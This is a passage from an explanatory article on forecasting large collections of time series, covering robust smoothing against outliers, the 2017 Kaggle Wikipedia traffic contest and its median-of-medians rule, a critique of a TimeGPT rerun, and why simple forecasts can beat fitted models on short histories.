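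Naive2 avoids the distortion in this case because its test finds no seasonality. But the same spike can make the test miss real seasonality. If sales swing smoothly by 30 units either side of 100 each year, the test statistic R is about 3.1, just above the threshold of 2.71. With the spike, R falls below 0.3 and Naive2 makes no seasonal adjustment. The Holt–Winters method, which adds smoothed seasonal terms to Holt's method, has no such test. In a synthetic series with outliers and uneven noise, *Time Series Using Exponential Smoothing Cells* (2017) found that Holt–Winters distorted the level, the trend and especially the seasonal terms.

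Squared error also leads software to choose the wrong smoothing parameter. After the spike of 900, the squared errors of simple smoothing add up to

810,000 × α / (2 − α)

which is about 143,000 at α = 0.3 and 43,000 at α = 0.1. Software that minimises squared error on the history will therefore prefer a low α. Gelper, Fried and Croux (2010), in *Robust Forecasting with Exponential and Holt–Winters Smoothing*, measured this effect on simulated series with a slowly changing trend. The average α chosen for Holt's method was 0.36 on clean data and 0.14 when 5% of observations were large upward outliers. In simple smoothing, a forecast with α = 0.14 needs 16 periods to cover 90% of a lasting change in level, against 6 periods with α = 0.36.

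### Breakdown points and the cost of a median

The breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest share of observations that, if replaced with arbitrary values, can push the estimate arbitrarily far. For a mean of seven values it is one in seven, since a single value can move the mean without limit, and it approaches zero as the window grows. For a median of seven values it is four in seven. If three of the values are huge, the median is still an ordinary value, though somewhat too high because it is the largest of the four ordinary ones. A trimmed mean, which discards a fixed share of the values at each end and averages the rest, falls in between. If it drops the highest and lowest of seven values, it withstands one spike but not two on the same side.

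On clean data, this protection reduces accuracy only slightly. If the noise is normal, the median of seven values has a variance 47% higher than their mean. But most of the forecast error comes from the noise in the next value, so the forecast's mean squared error rises by only about 6%. The protection reduces accuracy most when the level of the series really changes. The tables compare the two cases, where day 0 is the first day with sales of 1,000 and the shop makes a new forecast every day.

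Sales return to 100 on day 1:

| Forecast for day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Seasonal naive | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Mean of 7 days | 229 | 229 | 229 | 229 | 229 | 229 | 229 | 100 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.3 | 370 | 289 | 232 | 193 | 165 | 145 | 132 | 122 |
| Trimmed mean of 7 days | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
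| Median of 7 days | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Sales stay at 1,000:

| Forecast for day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Seasonal naive | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Mean of 7 days | 229 | 357 | 486 | 614 | 743 | 871 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.3 | 370 | 559 | 691 | 784 | 849 | 894 | 926 | 948 |
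| Trimmed mean of 7 days | 100 | 280 | 460 | 640 | 820 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Median of 7 days | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The median stays at the old level for three days and then jumps. A median over w values lags a change in level by about w/2 steps, so a 29-day median would miss the first two weeks of the new level.

The forecasts for day 1 are the same in both tables because the two histories are identical on the evening of day 0. At that point, no rule that uses only the series can distinguish a spike from a lasting change. Chen and Liu (1993) concluded in *Forecasting time series with outliers* that statistical detection procedures, too, often lack the information to classify an outlier near the end of a series. They saw this as a reason to combine forecasts with human judgment, which is not available for 100,000 series.

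A program can wait for more evidence before treating a change as a level shift. R Documentation's *robust.filter* describes a rule that detects a shift when more than half of the newest residuals in a window are large relative to the usual noise. The user sets how many residuals count as the newest. A larger number protects better against runs of outliers but delays the detection of a real shift. *Level Shifts, Temporary Changes and forecasting* (1995) found that leaving shifts and temporary changes untreated made the point forecasts of ARIMA models, the family Ledolter studied, considerably less accurate.

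### Cleaning the history and robust smoothing

The most common remedy is to clean the history before applying an ordinary method. Gelper and colleagues tested a version that fits a straight line to the latest 20 observations. If the newest observation is more than two standard deviations from the line, this version replaces it with the line's value.

Outliers weaken this rule because they pull the line towards them and inflate the standard deviation. In the shop's series, the rule catches the first and second days of a run of 1,000s. By the third day, the newest value is only 1.6 standard deviations from the line, and the program accepts it. This helps if the level has really changed, but it also lets a three-day spike through.

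Gelper and colleagues instead built the cleaning into the smoothing. When a new value arrives, the program computes its forecast error and compares it with a running estimate σ of the usual size of errors. It then replaces y(t) with

y*(t) = F(t) + the error, limited to the range from −2σ to +2σ

and updates the level and trend with y*(t). An ordinary value passes through unchanged. Each error also updates σ, but errors beyond 2σ all count the same, so with their settings even an enormous one raises σ by only 14%. The starting level is a median, and the program chooses α and β with a criterion that limits the influence of large errors.

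They simulated 1,000 series of 100 observations for each kind of data and forecast the next value, which was never an outlier. The table gives the mean squared error of three versions of Holt's method.

| Simulated history | Ordinary | Cleaned with the two-sigma rule | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 1.76 | 1.84 | 1.86 |
| 5% outliers, in both directions | 7.00 | 2.43 | 2.10 |
| 5% outliers, all upward | 32.26 | 10.34 | 2.21 |

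Robust smoothing raised the error by 6% on clean data and cut it by 93% when all the outliers were upward. Its average α stayed between 0.37 and 0.39 in all three cases. The method needed an estimate of σ that outliers could not inflate. With an estimate that they could inflate, the error on the series with upward outliers was 16.96 instead of 2.21. The two-sigma rule did badly on clean series whose trend wandered at random, with an error of 4.25 against 1.58 for the ordinary method. It kept rejecting good observations because they did not fit a straight line.

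Gelper and colleagues also forecast monthly sales of telephone extensions in an area of Canada, where a price promotion had produced two very high values just before the forecast origin. The mean squared error over the next five months was 2,423 for ordinary Holt–Winters, 174 after two-sigma cleaning and 37 for the robust version. This result comes from a single series, with the outliers where they distort forecasts most.

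In the shop example, if σ starts at 10, robust simple smoothing forecasts 107, 105 and 103 after the spike, while ordinary smoothing forecasts 370, 289 and 232. The drawback is again a slow response to real changes. If sales stay at 1,000, the robust forecast is only 174 after seven days, compared with 926 for ordinary smoothing.

Real collections contain both kinds of change, and the results on them are much less favourable. Crevits and Croux, in *Forecasting using Robust Exponential Smoothing with Damped Trend and Seasonal Components*, extended the method to fifteen kinds of exponential smoothing with automatic selection and tested it on all 3,003 series of the M3 competition. Its average sMAPE was 9.5% one step ahead, against 8.5% for the ordinary version, and 20.1% against 19.1% at 18 steps. The median errors were nearly equal (3.2% against 3.0% one step ahead, and 10.1% for both at 18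 steps), so the choice hardly mattered on most series. The robust version took about twice as long to compute, but still only a fraction of a second per series. Crevits and Croux advise checking each series for outliers and using the robust version only on those that have them.

That advice requires a reliable automatic check. *A study of outliers in the exponential smoothing approach to forecasting* (Koehler, Snyder and colleagues, 2012) added spikes, level shifts and temporary changes to the smoothing model, and found that identifying them automatically improved forecasts on simulated and real series. Treating level shifts separately may explain part of the difference from the M3 result, since limiting every large error slows the response to a real shift.

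*Solving Convex Quadratic Optimization with Indicators Over Structured Graphs* (2026) uses more computation to estimate the smoothed series and the outliers together, with a fixed penalty for each observation treated as an outlier. On one series of network traffic to a cloud server, ordinary smoothing had a mean squared forecast error of 16.89 with α = 0.5, 9.87 with α = 0.2 and 25.70 with α = 0.05. With a high α the forecasts followed the spikes, and with a low α they lagged behind real changes. With outlier correction the errors fell to 0.32, 0.46 and 0.22, respectively, so the choice of α mattered far less. But a series of 1,000 observations took 54 seconds on average, so 100,000 such series would take about two months on one machine.

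### Li and Moore's impulse detection

Li and Moore (2008), in *Forecasting Web Page Views*, wanted to remove the after-effects of spikes without slowing the response to real changes. They noticed that the two leave different patterns of errors. In the shop example, a spike gives simple smoothing an error of +900 and then one of −270, because the forecast is now too high. A lasting rise gives errors of +900, +630 and +441, all with the same sign. Their program therefore looks for two large errors of opposite sign close together. After each new observation it goes through these steps:

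1. Take the forecast errors of the previous 50 periods, discard 10% of them as outliers, and compute the standard deviation of the rest.
2. Divide the newest error by this standard deviation.
3. Search the last ten periods for an earlier error of opposite sign. If both errors exceed about 2.5 standard deviations, mark the stretch between them as an impulse.
4. If there is an impulse, reset the seasonal terms of those ten periods to their values one season earlier. Set the level to the average of the level before the window and the newest seasonally adjusted value, and set the trend to zero.

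In the shop example, the forecasts are 370 on day 1 and 100 from day 2 on. The first forecast after a spike is as bad as with ordinary smoothing, but the method follows a clean level shift just as fast. Gelper and colleagues make the opposite compromise, with a method that protects the first forecast but delays the response to a shift. The calculation needs only a few additions and multiplications per observation, so it suits very large collections.

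Li and Moore tested impulse detection on daily views of two research groups' websites and hourly views of CiteSeer, an academic search engine. One of the websites had strong spikes, including a one-day jump on day 404. Impulse detection reduced the error substantially on that series but only slightly on the other two, which had no strong spikes, so the evidence that it works on real spikes comes from a single website.

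### Tests with pretrained models in 2025 and 2026

*Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) tested how outliers in the input history affect pretrained forecasting models, which are large neural networks that forecast new series without further training. It added spikes to a sine wave and repeated each experiment 30 times. The forecasts of Chronos-Bolt, which feeds the size of each value directly into the network, got steadily worse as the spikes grew. Its predecessor, Chronos, first sorts values into bins, which makes moderate spikes less extreme in the network's input. Chronos's forecasts worsened less on average but were less consistent, because the model sometimes forecast a spike of its own.

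A larger simulation by Ebrahim and colleagues shifted about 3% of the points in each history by four to six standard deviations but added no outliers to the values being forecast. The outliers changed the error of Google's TimesFM-3 relative to that of an automatically selected ARIMA model by 14% on one seasonal process and 10% on another, both in favour of TimesFM-3. Without outliers, ARIMA was 21% to 26% more accurate on one of these processes when it had at least four years of monthly data. With outliers, it still led at two of the three series lengths, by 15% and 5%. The ARIMA model had no outlier treatment, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the lost accuracy a cleaning step would have recovered.

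*TS-Fault* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on six datasets, with realistic faults placed in the part of the history that mattered most for the forecast. Temporary faults left the ranking of the models largely unchanged. Lasting changes in how the series behaved reshuffled the ranking and caused all the catastrophic failures. The pretrained models were the most accurate on clean data and the most fragile. But the test always scores forecasts against the unaltered future, so a model that adapts to a lasting change loses accuracy. In the level shifts that Ebrahim and colleagues simulated, the new level continued, and the lead of TimesFM-3 over ARIMA grew with the size of the shift. The two tests reward opposite responses to a lasting change, which is the same conflict as in the two tables for the shop.

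### Outliers that will recur

A value that looks extreme may be the most useful one in a series. In the quarterly toy sales from the first section, the median is 20, and a common robust estimate of the standard deviation, 1.48 times the median distance from the median, is 7.4. A two-sigma rule on the raw data would lower the last two Christmas peaks, 36 and 38, to 34.8, although sales the next Christmas were 42. The program should therefore remove the seasonal pattern before checking for outliers, or compare each value only with values from the same quarter in other years.

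Forecasting promotions and moving holidays requires a calendar of events. The seasonal naive method repeats last year's Easter peak on the same date, so when the holiday moves, it forecasts too much on the old date and too little on the new one. A better procedure is to mark the known event days, estimate normal sales from the other days, and store the event's effect separately. If a promotion lifted sales from 100 to 1,000, the forecast stays at 100 on ordinary days and rises to 1,000 only when the next similar promotion is due. The telephone promotion in Canada was an outlier for forecasting the months that followed, but it would have been the best available guide to a second promotion. Li and Moore did not use scheduled events, but expected them to help predict spikes.

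When a series has frequent upward bursts, cleaning also removes real sales. This moves the forecast from the mean towards the median, which can reduce absolute error but still leave a company short of stock, as the previous section showed.

### Outliers in the scores

Spikes in the test period can hide real differences between methods. Suppose one method is off by 10 units a day and another by 20, but on one day out of 28 a spike gives both an error of 900. Without the spike, the first method's error is half the second's. With it, the mean absolute errors are 42 and 51, and the root mean squared errors are nearly equal at 170.4 and 171.2. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) therefore rates MASE as more robust than RMSSE and, for more protection, recommends medians or geometric means of the errors.

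In Li and Moore's results on real data, the largest errors changed which model scored best. Their main score was the square root of the summed squared errors divided by the summed squares of the series. For one-day forecasts of the website with strong spikes, Holt–Winters with impulse detection scored 38.60%, ahead of all four settings of a more elaborate model. Without the largest 5% of errors, it scored 16.76%, and one setting of the other model was slightly better at 16.53%. Trimmed scores measure accuracy on ordinary days, but they are a poor guide for someone who has to keep servers running on the day of a news story, because they leave out that day's errors.

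A spike in the known history distorts the scaled measures in the other direction. If a series of 100 days normally changes by 10 units a day, one spike of 900 adds two changes of about 900 to the denominator. The same forecasts then get a MASE about a third as large and an RMSSE about a thirteenth as large, so the series counts for much less in an equally weighted average.

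## How well did medians of medians forecast 145,000 Wikipedia pages?

Daily view counts for Wikipedia pages are skewed, with many zeros and sudden spikes. Entrants in Kaggle's 2017 contest, Web Traffic Time Series Forecasting, had to forecast 145,063 such series about two months ahead. A neural network won, but one of the best-known entries was a rule that computes a few medians per page.

Each series counts one kind of visit to one page. One, for example, counts visits by web crawlers to the Chinese article on 2NE1, a South Korean pop group. Up to the end of 2016, it had a median of 16 views a day and a maximum of 490. *Deep Learning in Multiple Multistep Time Series Prediction* (Zang, 2017) summarises the whole collection. On the last day of 2016, the median series had 125 views, the mean was 1,443, and the busiest page had 26 million. On an average day, about 11,300 series, or 8%, had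 no recorded value, and 652 series had none in the first 550 days.

The contest data did not distinguish missing values from days without views. *When, Not How Much* (2026) found that 79% of the zeros in a later version of the data, which runs to June 2022, were missing values. Such gaps would make a page's mean too low, but they have little effect on its median as long as they fill well under half of the window.

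The competition had two rounds. In the first, entrants had data up to the end of 2016 and forecast 1 January to 1 March 2017. In the second, which decided the prizes, they had data up to 10 September 2017 and forecast the 62 days from 13 September to 13 November. According to *TSPP* (2023), the organisers left out pages that no longer existed by the end. Scores from the two rounds are not comparable, because some months are harder to forecast than others.

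The contest measured error with sMAPE, which favours forecasts near the median on skewed series. Every page counted equally, whether it had two views a day or millions. Under the contest rules, reproduced in *DSGym* (2026), a forecast of zero counted as zero error on a day with no views, so rounding a forecast of 0.4 down to zero cut that day's error from 200% to 0%.

### The rule

A Kaggle user called safavieh published the best-known median rule as a kernel, a notebook that other entrants could copy. Nixtla's *Forecasting 145,000 Time Series in 7 Minutes with TimeGPT* gives the code of a version that the company, a seller of forecasting software, tested in 2026. For each page, the program goes through these steps:

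1. Replace missing values with zero, and drop all the zeros before the first recorded view.
2. Compute the medians of the last 6, 12, 18, 30, 48, 78, 126, 203 and 329 days, skipping any window longer than the remaining record.
3. Take the median of these medians.
4. Forecast that number for every future day.

A page that has never had a view gets a forecast of zero. If fewer than six days remain after step 1, the program uses the plain median of those days.

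Here is a small example with windows of 3, 5 and 7 days. A page has had these daily views, the latest last:

20, 22, 21, 19, 23, 400, 380

The median is 380 for the last three values, 23 for the last five, and 22 for all seven. The median of these three medians is 23, so the rule forecasts 23 views a day. The mean of the seven days is 126, and the naive forecast is 380.

If views fall back to 21 the next day, the median of medians forecast of 23 has an sMAPE of 9%, compared with 143% for the mean and 179% for the naive forecast. If views stay at 380, the error is 0% for the naive forecast, 100% for the mean and 177% for the median of medians. A two-month horizon favours the low forecast because most news stories fade well before it ends. Even if views stay at 380 for five more days before returning to 21, the average error over 60 days is 23% for the median of medians, 139% for the mean and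 164% for the naive forecast.

### What the nine windows add

Each window is about 1.6 times as long as the one before it, the ratio that neighbouring Fibonacci numbers approach. The windows cover short, medium and long stretches of past data, so nobody has to choose a window length for each page.

The median of medians gives the same forecast as a plain 48-day median on a page whose views rise steadily, or jump once and stay at the new level. After a jump, each window's median switches when the new level fills more than half of the window, so the shorter windows switch first. The middle window of the nine is 48 days long, so the forecast changes after 25 days.

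The median of medians and the 48-day median differ when a page has been busy for some weeks and is quiet again. Suppose a page normally has 100 views a day, then had 1,000 a day for 30 days, and has been back at 100 for the last ten. The 48-day window contains 30 busy days, so its median is 1,000. The 30-day window also has a median of 1,000, but the other seven windows have a median of 100, so the median of medians forecasts 100.

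For a page with a full history, a burst must cover at least 24 of the last 48 days to pull the forecast far from the usual level, because it has to distort five of the nine medians. But the forecast is flat, so it cannot follow a trend or a weekly pattern.

### Weekdays, holidays and first-round scores

Many entrants tried to add the weekly pattern. Tompitak (2017), in *Kaggle*, took the median of the last 50 days separately for weekdays and weekends. On a sample of 1,200 pages, with the last quarter of the record held out, this lowered the average sMAPE only from 52.48% to 52.36%. Tompitak also tried Prophet, a Facebook package that fits a trend and seasonal curves to each series. Its average sMAPE was 64.48%, even though he picked the best of four versions for each page. When a yearly seasonal curve is fitted to only 18 months of data, it can easily reproduce a single burst as a recurring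 pattern.

Another user, gvyshnya (2017), also separated public holidays in *Simple benchmark prediction of Wikipedia traffic with median*, using the last 49 days and a holiday calendar for each language. English pages got American holidays and Chinese pages got Taiwanese ones. The holiday median is therefore based on very few days, sometimes just one. If the window contains no comparable day, the code forecasts zero, which is a bad guess for any page with regular traffic.

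Zang used five medians instead of nine. One covered the last week. Zang computed the other four separately for each day of the week, over the last three weeks, the last nine weeks, the last 365 days, and January and February of the previous year. The final forecast was the median of the five. Adding six-week and twelve-week windows made the results worse.

All the scores in this table are for the first round.

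| Forecast | sMAPE | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the last 60 days | 46.5% | Zang |
| Zang's recurrent network | 45.9% | Zang |
| Median of 50 days, weekdays and weekends apart | 45.2% | Tompitak |
| safavieh's median of medians | 44.9% | Nixtla |
| Median of five medians, mostly by day of the week | 44.3% | Zang |
| Median of those five and the network's forecast | 43.6% | Zang |

Safavieh's rule had 3% to 4% less error than the plain 60-day median, so most of its accuracy came from using a median. Tompitak's entry was about halfway up the leaderboard in July 2017, so about half of the entries were then less accurate than forecasts based on two numbers per page.

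Zang's network was less accurate than the medians, but it was a weak comparison. It had a single hidden layer, and Zang tuned the network by hand. It also received each page's whole history in one step, so it did not use the recurrence that lets such networks process a sequence day by day. Combining its forecasts with the medians was still slightly more accurate than using the medians alone, presumably because their errors differed.

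### The final round

In *WTF*, Almeida describes an entry based mostly on medians that provisionally ranked 74th of 1,095 teams. Its sMAPE was 39.72%, 14% higher than the best team's 34.79%. He does not state which days these provisional scores cover, so they do not show an improvement on the 44.9% from the first round.

Almeida also tried to predict spikes from dates mentioned in the pages' text, such as birthdays and anniversaries of deaths. About 9,500 English pages had a date that fell within the record, and their views rose around those days. Raising the forecasts around those days helped a little on these pages but had virtually no effect on the total score, because these pages were a small part of the collection.

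The strongest known entry that relied on medians finished eighth, with an error around 6% higher than the winner's. According to Bojer and Meldgaard, the entrant split the pages into two groups. For pages with a clear signal, he used Kalman filters, which keep a running estimate of quantities such as the level and update it after each observation, correcting it more when it is uncertain. For noisy pages, he used the median of moving medians over different windows.

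Neural networks took six of the first eight places, although Almeida had expected complex models to suffer because the organisers released the last data only a day and a half before the deadline. Bojer and Meldgaard found descriptions of four entries between 11th and 19th place. All four combined a neural network or decision trees with time series methods, a category that includes moving averages and medians.

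### How the winning network worked

The winner, Artur Suilin, used a global model. The code and notes that Suilin (2018) published describe how it makes a forecast:

1. Take the logarithm of each day's views plus one, which makes spikes less extreme. Then rescale each page's series to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.
2. Feed the recent history, one day at a time, into a recurrent network (the encoder). After each day it updates a list of numbers, its state, that summarises the history so far.
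3. Pass the final state to a second recurrent network (the decoder), which produces the forecasts one day at a time and takes each forecast as an input for the next.

The inputs also include the day of the week, the site, the language and the type of visitor. Because the rescaling removes the difference between popular and obscure pages, Suilin added each page's median views as a separate input.

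Recurrent networks tend to lose information from the start of a long sequence, which makes yearly patterns hard for them to learn. Suilin first built an elaborate attention mechanism to give the decoder access to selected past days. He then replaced it by adding the page's views from a quarter, half a year and a year earlier as inputs, which was much simpler and slightly more accurate.

Suilin could not train the network on sMAPE itself. On days without views it is the same for every positive forecast, which gives the training algorithm no direction to follow. He used a smoothed version:

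loss = 2 × |y − F| / max(|y| + |F| + 0.1, 0.6)

When the true value y is 0, this loss rises in proportion to the forecast F up to F = 0.5 and then begins to level off, so training can push the forecast down to zero. He rounded the final forecasts to whole numbers.

The data were so noisy that accuracy varied a lot between training runs with different random starts, and from one training step to the next. Suilin therefore trained three networks, saved each at ten points late in training, and averaged the 30 forecasts. He also ran an automated search for good settings. The best had validation errors between 35.49% and 35.52%, although some used 84 days of history and others 269. He concluded that noise in the data probably limited accuracy more than the network's design did.

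Bojer and Meldgaard put the winner's error at 0.73 times that of the naive forecast and the 50th-placed entry's at 0.82 times. The naive forecast was more accurate here than their other benchmark, the seasonal naive forecast. The eighth-placed entry's error was 6% above the winner's, or about 0.77 times that of the naive forecast, so it achieved roughly five sixths of the winner's improvement. These ratios are somewhat uncertain because Bojer and Meldgaard list a forecast horizon of 12 to 42 days, which does not match the contest's dates.

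### The 2026 rerun

Nixtla compared the median of medians with its own product TimeGPT 2.1, a pretrained forecasting model. It tested both on the last 60 days of the published record, from July to September 2017. This period differs from both of the contest's test periods.

| Method | Mean sMAPE | Median sMAPE | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of medians | 43.0% | 34.8% | 8.4 seconds |
| TimeGPT 2.1 | 34.9% | 29.3% | 6.6 minutes |

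TimeGPT's mean error was 19% lower. It took 47 times as long, but it forecast the whole collection in under seven minutes, which is fast enough for daily forecasts.

The comparison in *TimeGPT vs. Fibonacci Median on Wikipedia Web Traffic Forecasting* (gee-senbong, 2026) is flawed. Its script runs TimeGPT only on pages from seven language editions of Wikipedia, but scores the medians on all 145,063 series, including those from Wikimedia Commons and MediaWiki. This mismatch is unlikely to explain the whole gap. If the omitted pages were an eighth of the collection, the medians' error on those pages would have to average about 100% for the medians to match TimeGPT on the rest.

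The script also drops days on which both the forecast and the actual value are zero, whereas the contest counted them as perfect, so the median rule gets no credit in the script for correct zeros. Suppose a page has no views on 55 of the 60 days and one view on each of the other five. A forecast of zero scores 17% under the contest's rule but 200% in the script, while a constant forecast of 0.3 scores 192% under both. Because of this scoring difference, TimeGPT's 34.9% cannot be compared with the similar scores of the contest's best teams. Nixtla tested neither the winning network nor medians by day of the week.

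TimeGPT may also have been trained on these page views, including the 60 days it was asked to forecast, so its lead may partly reflect memorised data. The *Monash Time Series Forecasting Archive* (2021), a public collection of test data, contains all 145,063 series up to 10 September 2017. *TimeGPT-1* (2023), the paper on the first version of the model, describes a training set of more than 100 billion publicly available data points and lists web traffic among the subjects, but does not name the datasets. *Time-MoE* (2024) shows that at least one other pretrained model was trained on the contest's data. Nixtla does not discuss this possibility for TimeGPT in its account of the rerun. It could easily run a cleaner test on days after TimeGPT's training ended, because Wikimedia publishes new daily view counts through the public interface that Almeida used for his last day of data.

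## Why can a rule that estimates almost nothing beat a fitted model?

A fitted model can lose to a crude rule even if it has exactly the right form, because someone has to estimate its parameters from a limited history. The expected squared error of a forecast has three parts:

expected squared error = noise + squared bias + estimation variance

Noise is the part of the next value that nobody can forecast from the past. Bias here means the gap that would remain between a method's forecast and the best possible one if the history were endless. This gap can be positive on one day and negative on another. Estimation variance arises because histories are short, and a different stretch of the same series would have produced different parameter estimates and therefore a different forecast.

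A flexible model usually has a small bias, but every fitted parameter adds estimation variance. The naive forecast has no parameters to estimate, so its estimation variance is zero, though its bias can be large. Longer histories reduce estimation variance but not bias, so simple rules have their best chance on short series.

### A first-order autoregression

In a first-order autoregression, each value keeps a fraction φ of the previous value's distance from the mean μ, plus an unpredictable shock e:

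y(t) = μ + φ × [y(t−1) − μ] + e(t)

Suppose the series has a variance of 1 and φ = 0.9. A forecaster who knows μ and φ can predict everything except the shock, which has a variance of 1 − φ² = 0.19. The naive forecast leaves out the pull back towards the mean, so its error is the shock minus (1−φ) × [y(T) − μ]. The second term is the bias, and its average square is 0.1² = 0.01, so the naive forecast has an error variance of 0.19 + 0.01 = 0.20.

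Estimating μ and φ from n observations multiplies the error variance by roughly 1 + 2/n, adding 1/n for each parameter. With 20 observations, the correct model's error variance rises from 0.19 to 0.19 × 1.1 = 0.209, which is higher than the naive forecast's 0.20. The model needs about 38 observations to match the naive forecast.

The naive forecast is the same model with φ set to 1. That guess is wrong by 0.1, but an estimate of φ from 20 observations has a standard error of about 0.1 too. Fitting the model also requires estimating the mean, which drops out of the formula when φ = 1.

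The historical mean corresponds to the opposite guess, φ = 0. Its error variance is 1 if the mean is known exactly, and the naive forecast's is 2 × (1−φ). The naive forecast therefore beats the mean if φ is above 0.5. The last column of the table gives the history length at which the fitted model becomes as accurate as the naive forecast, 2 × (1+φ) / (1−φ). This approximation is rough for very short histories.

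| φ | Ideal forecast | Naive | Known mean | Observations needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.91 | 1.40 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1 | 6 |
| 0.7 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 1 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 1 | 38 |
| 0.95 | 0.098 | 0.100 | 1 | 78 |
| 0.99 | 0.0199 | 0.0200 | 1 | 398 |

The last rows matter most for business and economic data, which are often highly persistent. But the naive forecast's lead there is small. With φ = 0.99 and 100 observations, the fitted model's error variance is about 1.5% higher.

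These results are for forecasts one step ahead. For h steps ahead, φ^h replaces φ in the error variances, and the naive forecast's bias grows quickly. With φ = 0.9, it beats the mean only up to six steps ahead. At twelve steps, the error variance is 0.92 for the ideal forecast, 1 for the mean and 1.44 for the naive forecast. This is consistent with simulations by Ebrahim and colleagues, who forecast 12 steps ahead. On an autoregression with φ = 0.7 and 24 observations, the naive forecast had a MASE of 1.65, compared with 1.49 for an automatically selected ARIMA model.

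### The cost of choosing a model

So far the forecaster has known the right form of the model. In a large collection, a program has to choose it for each series. For an ARIMA model without seasonality it chooses three orders: the number of past values p, the number of past errors q, and the number of times it replaces the series by its changes. The software that Ebrahim and colleagues used allows p + q up to 5, which gives 21 pairs. It searches among them for the lowest corrected Akaike information criterion (AICc). For n observations and k parameters, and apart from a constant, this is

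AICc = n × log(mean squared error on the history) + 2k + 2k(k+1) / (n − k − 1)

The last two terms penalise extra parameters, but the first depends on a noisy history, so the best score is partly due to luck. Suppose ten models are equally good, and luck gives each one's score a standard deviation of 5%. If the scores are independent, the best model will look nearly 8% better than average, and another model would score best on a different stretch of data.

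To measure how much error automatic order selection adds, Ebrahim and colleagues also tested an ARIMA model with the true orders, which left only the parameters to estimate. On three processes with 24 observations each, automatic selection raised the error by 9.9% to 13.9%. For the autoregression with φ = 0.7, the MASE was 1.35 with the true orders and 1.49 with automatic selection.

Automatic ARIMA also lost to the naive forecast on one of the three processes, a series that drifted slowly upwards and whose successive changes were correlated. With 24 observations, the naive forecast had a MASE of 4.41, against 5.28 for automatic ARIMA. Model selection explains only part of this gap, because removing even the largest selection penalty, 13.9%, would leave ARIMA with a MASE of about 4.63. Estimating the parameters was therefore enough to make it lose. The naive forecast was still more accurate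 with 48 observations (4.25 against 4.68), but ARIMA was more accurate with 96 (3.94 against 4.13).

### Two years of monthly data

Seasonal models need many more parameters, so model selection can make larger errors on short seasonal series. Ebrahim and colleagues generated 200 monthly series from an exponential smoothing process with level, trend and season. The level started at 100, with a seasonal swing of 10 units either side, and the random shocks had a standard deviation of 2. The classical methods all received the true season length of 12 months. The table shows their MASE over the next 12 months.

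| Observations | Seasonal naive | Automatic exponential smoothing | Automatic ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1.14 | 3.03 | 1.57 |
| 48 | 1.11 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| 96 | 1.08 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| 200 | 1.04 | 0.68 | 0.63 |

Automatic exponential smoothing searches a family of models that includes the true one, but with two years of data its error was 2.7 times that of copying last year's values. The program chose simple exponential smoothing for all 200 series, so the error came from forecasting a flat line for series with a strong yearly swing, not from overfitting a seasonal pattern. Automatic ARIMA never chose a seasonal model either, but its error was smaller, probably because it can partly continue a wave from the last few values.

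The AICc formula explains the choice. Seasonal smoothing without a trend has 15 parameters: two smoothing parameters, a starting level, 11 free seasonal effects and the error variance. Simple smoothing has three. With 24 observations, the penalties are 90 and 7.2, so AICc selects the seasonal form only if its mean squared error on the history is at least about 31 times smaller than that of simple smoothing. With 48 observations, the penalties fall to 45 and 6.5, and a factor of about 2.2 is enough. With that longer history, the program chose a seasonal form for every series, and its forecast error was a third lower than that of the seasonal naive forecast.

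The same thing happened on a seasonal ARIMA process with 24 observations. Seasonal naive had a MASE of 1.03, compared with 2.28 for automatic ARIMA and 3.60 for automatic exponential smoothing. Standard R packages failed in the same way on both processes, so a fault in one program cannot explain the result.

The seasonal naive forecast estimates nothing, but it uses the length of the season. In a further experiment with randomly drawn parameters, Ebrahim and colleagues let the classical methods use the 12-month season only if the M4 seasonality test found one. They applied the test only to series with at least three full cycles, so they treated every series of 24 observations as non-seasonal, and the seasonal naive forecast became the plain naive forecast. On the seasonal ARIMA process, the naive forecast's MASE rose from 1.09 to 4.26, while automatic ARIMA stayed at 2.30 because it had not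 used the season before. Knowing the season length therefore removed about three quarters of the naive forecast's error. Organisations usually know this length because they know whether their data are monthly or daily.

These simulated series suit the seasonal naive forecast unusually well, because the season is large and regular. Ebrahim and colleagues also forecast 1,000 real monthly series from M4 using only the last 24 observations of each. The seasonal naive forecast had a MASE of 1.31, worse than automatic ARIMA (1.18), Theta (1.15) and automatic exponential smoothing (1.13). With the full histories, typically 281 months, ARIMA's MASE fell to 0.94. Short histories therefore made ARIMA less accurate on real data too, but it still beat the seasonal naive forecast. For a large collection, a sensible precaution is to make the program use a seasonal method, such as the seasonal naive forecast,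 on short series with a known and strong season.

### Averaging instead of choosing

A program that cannot reliably choose the best model can average the forecasts of several. If two unbiased forecasts have the same error variance and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of the two has an error variance (1+ρ)/2 times as large. With ρ = 0.8 the factor is 0.9, a reduction of 10%. For m such forecasts it is

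ρ + (1−ρ) / m

so four forecasts reduce the variance by 15%, and no number of them can reduce it by more than 20%. The errors that all the forecasts share remain. This is why the choice of methods matters more than their number, and why a tenth variant of exponential smoothing adds little.

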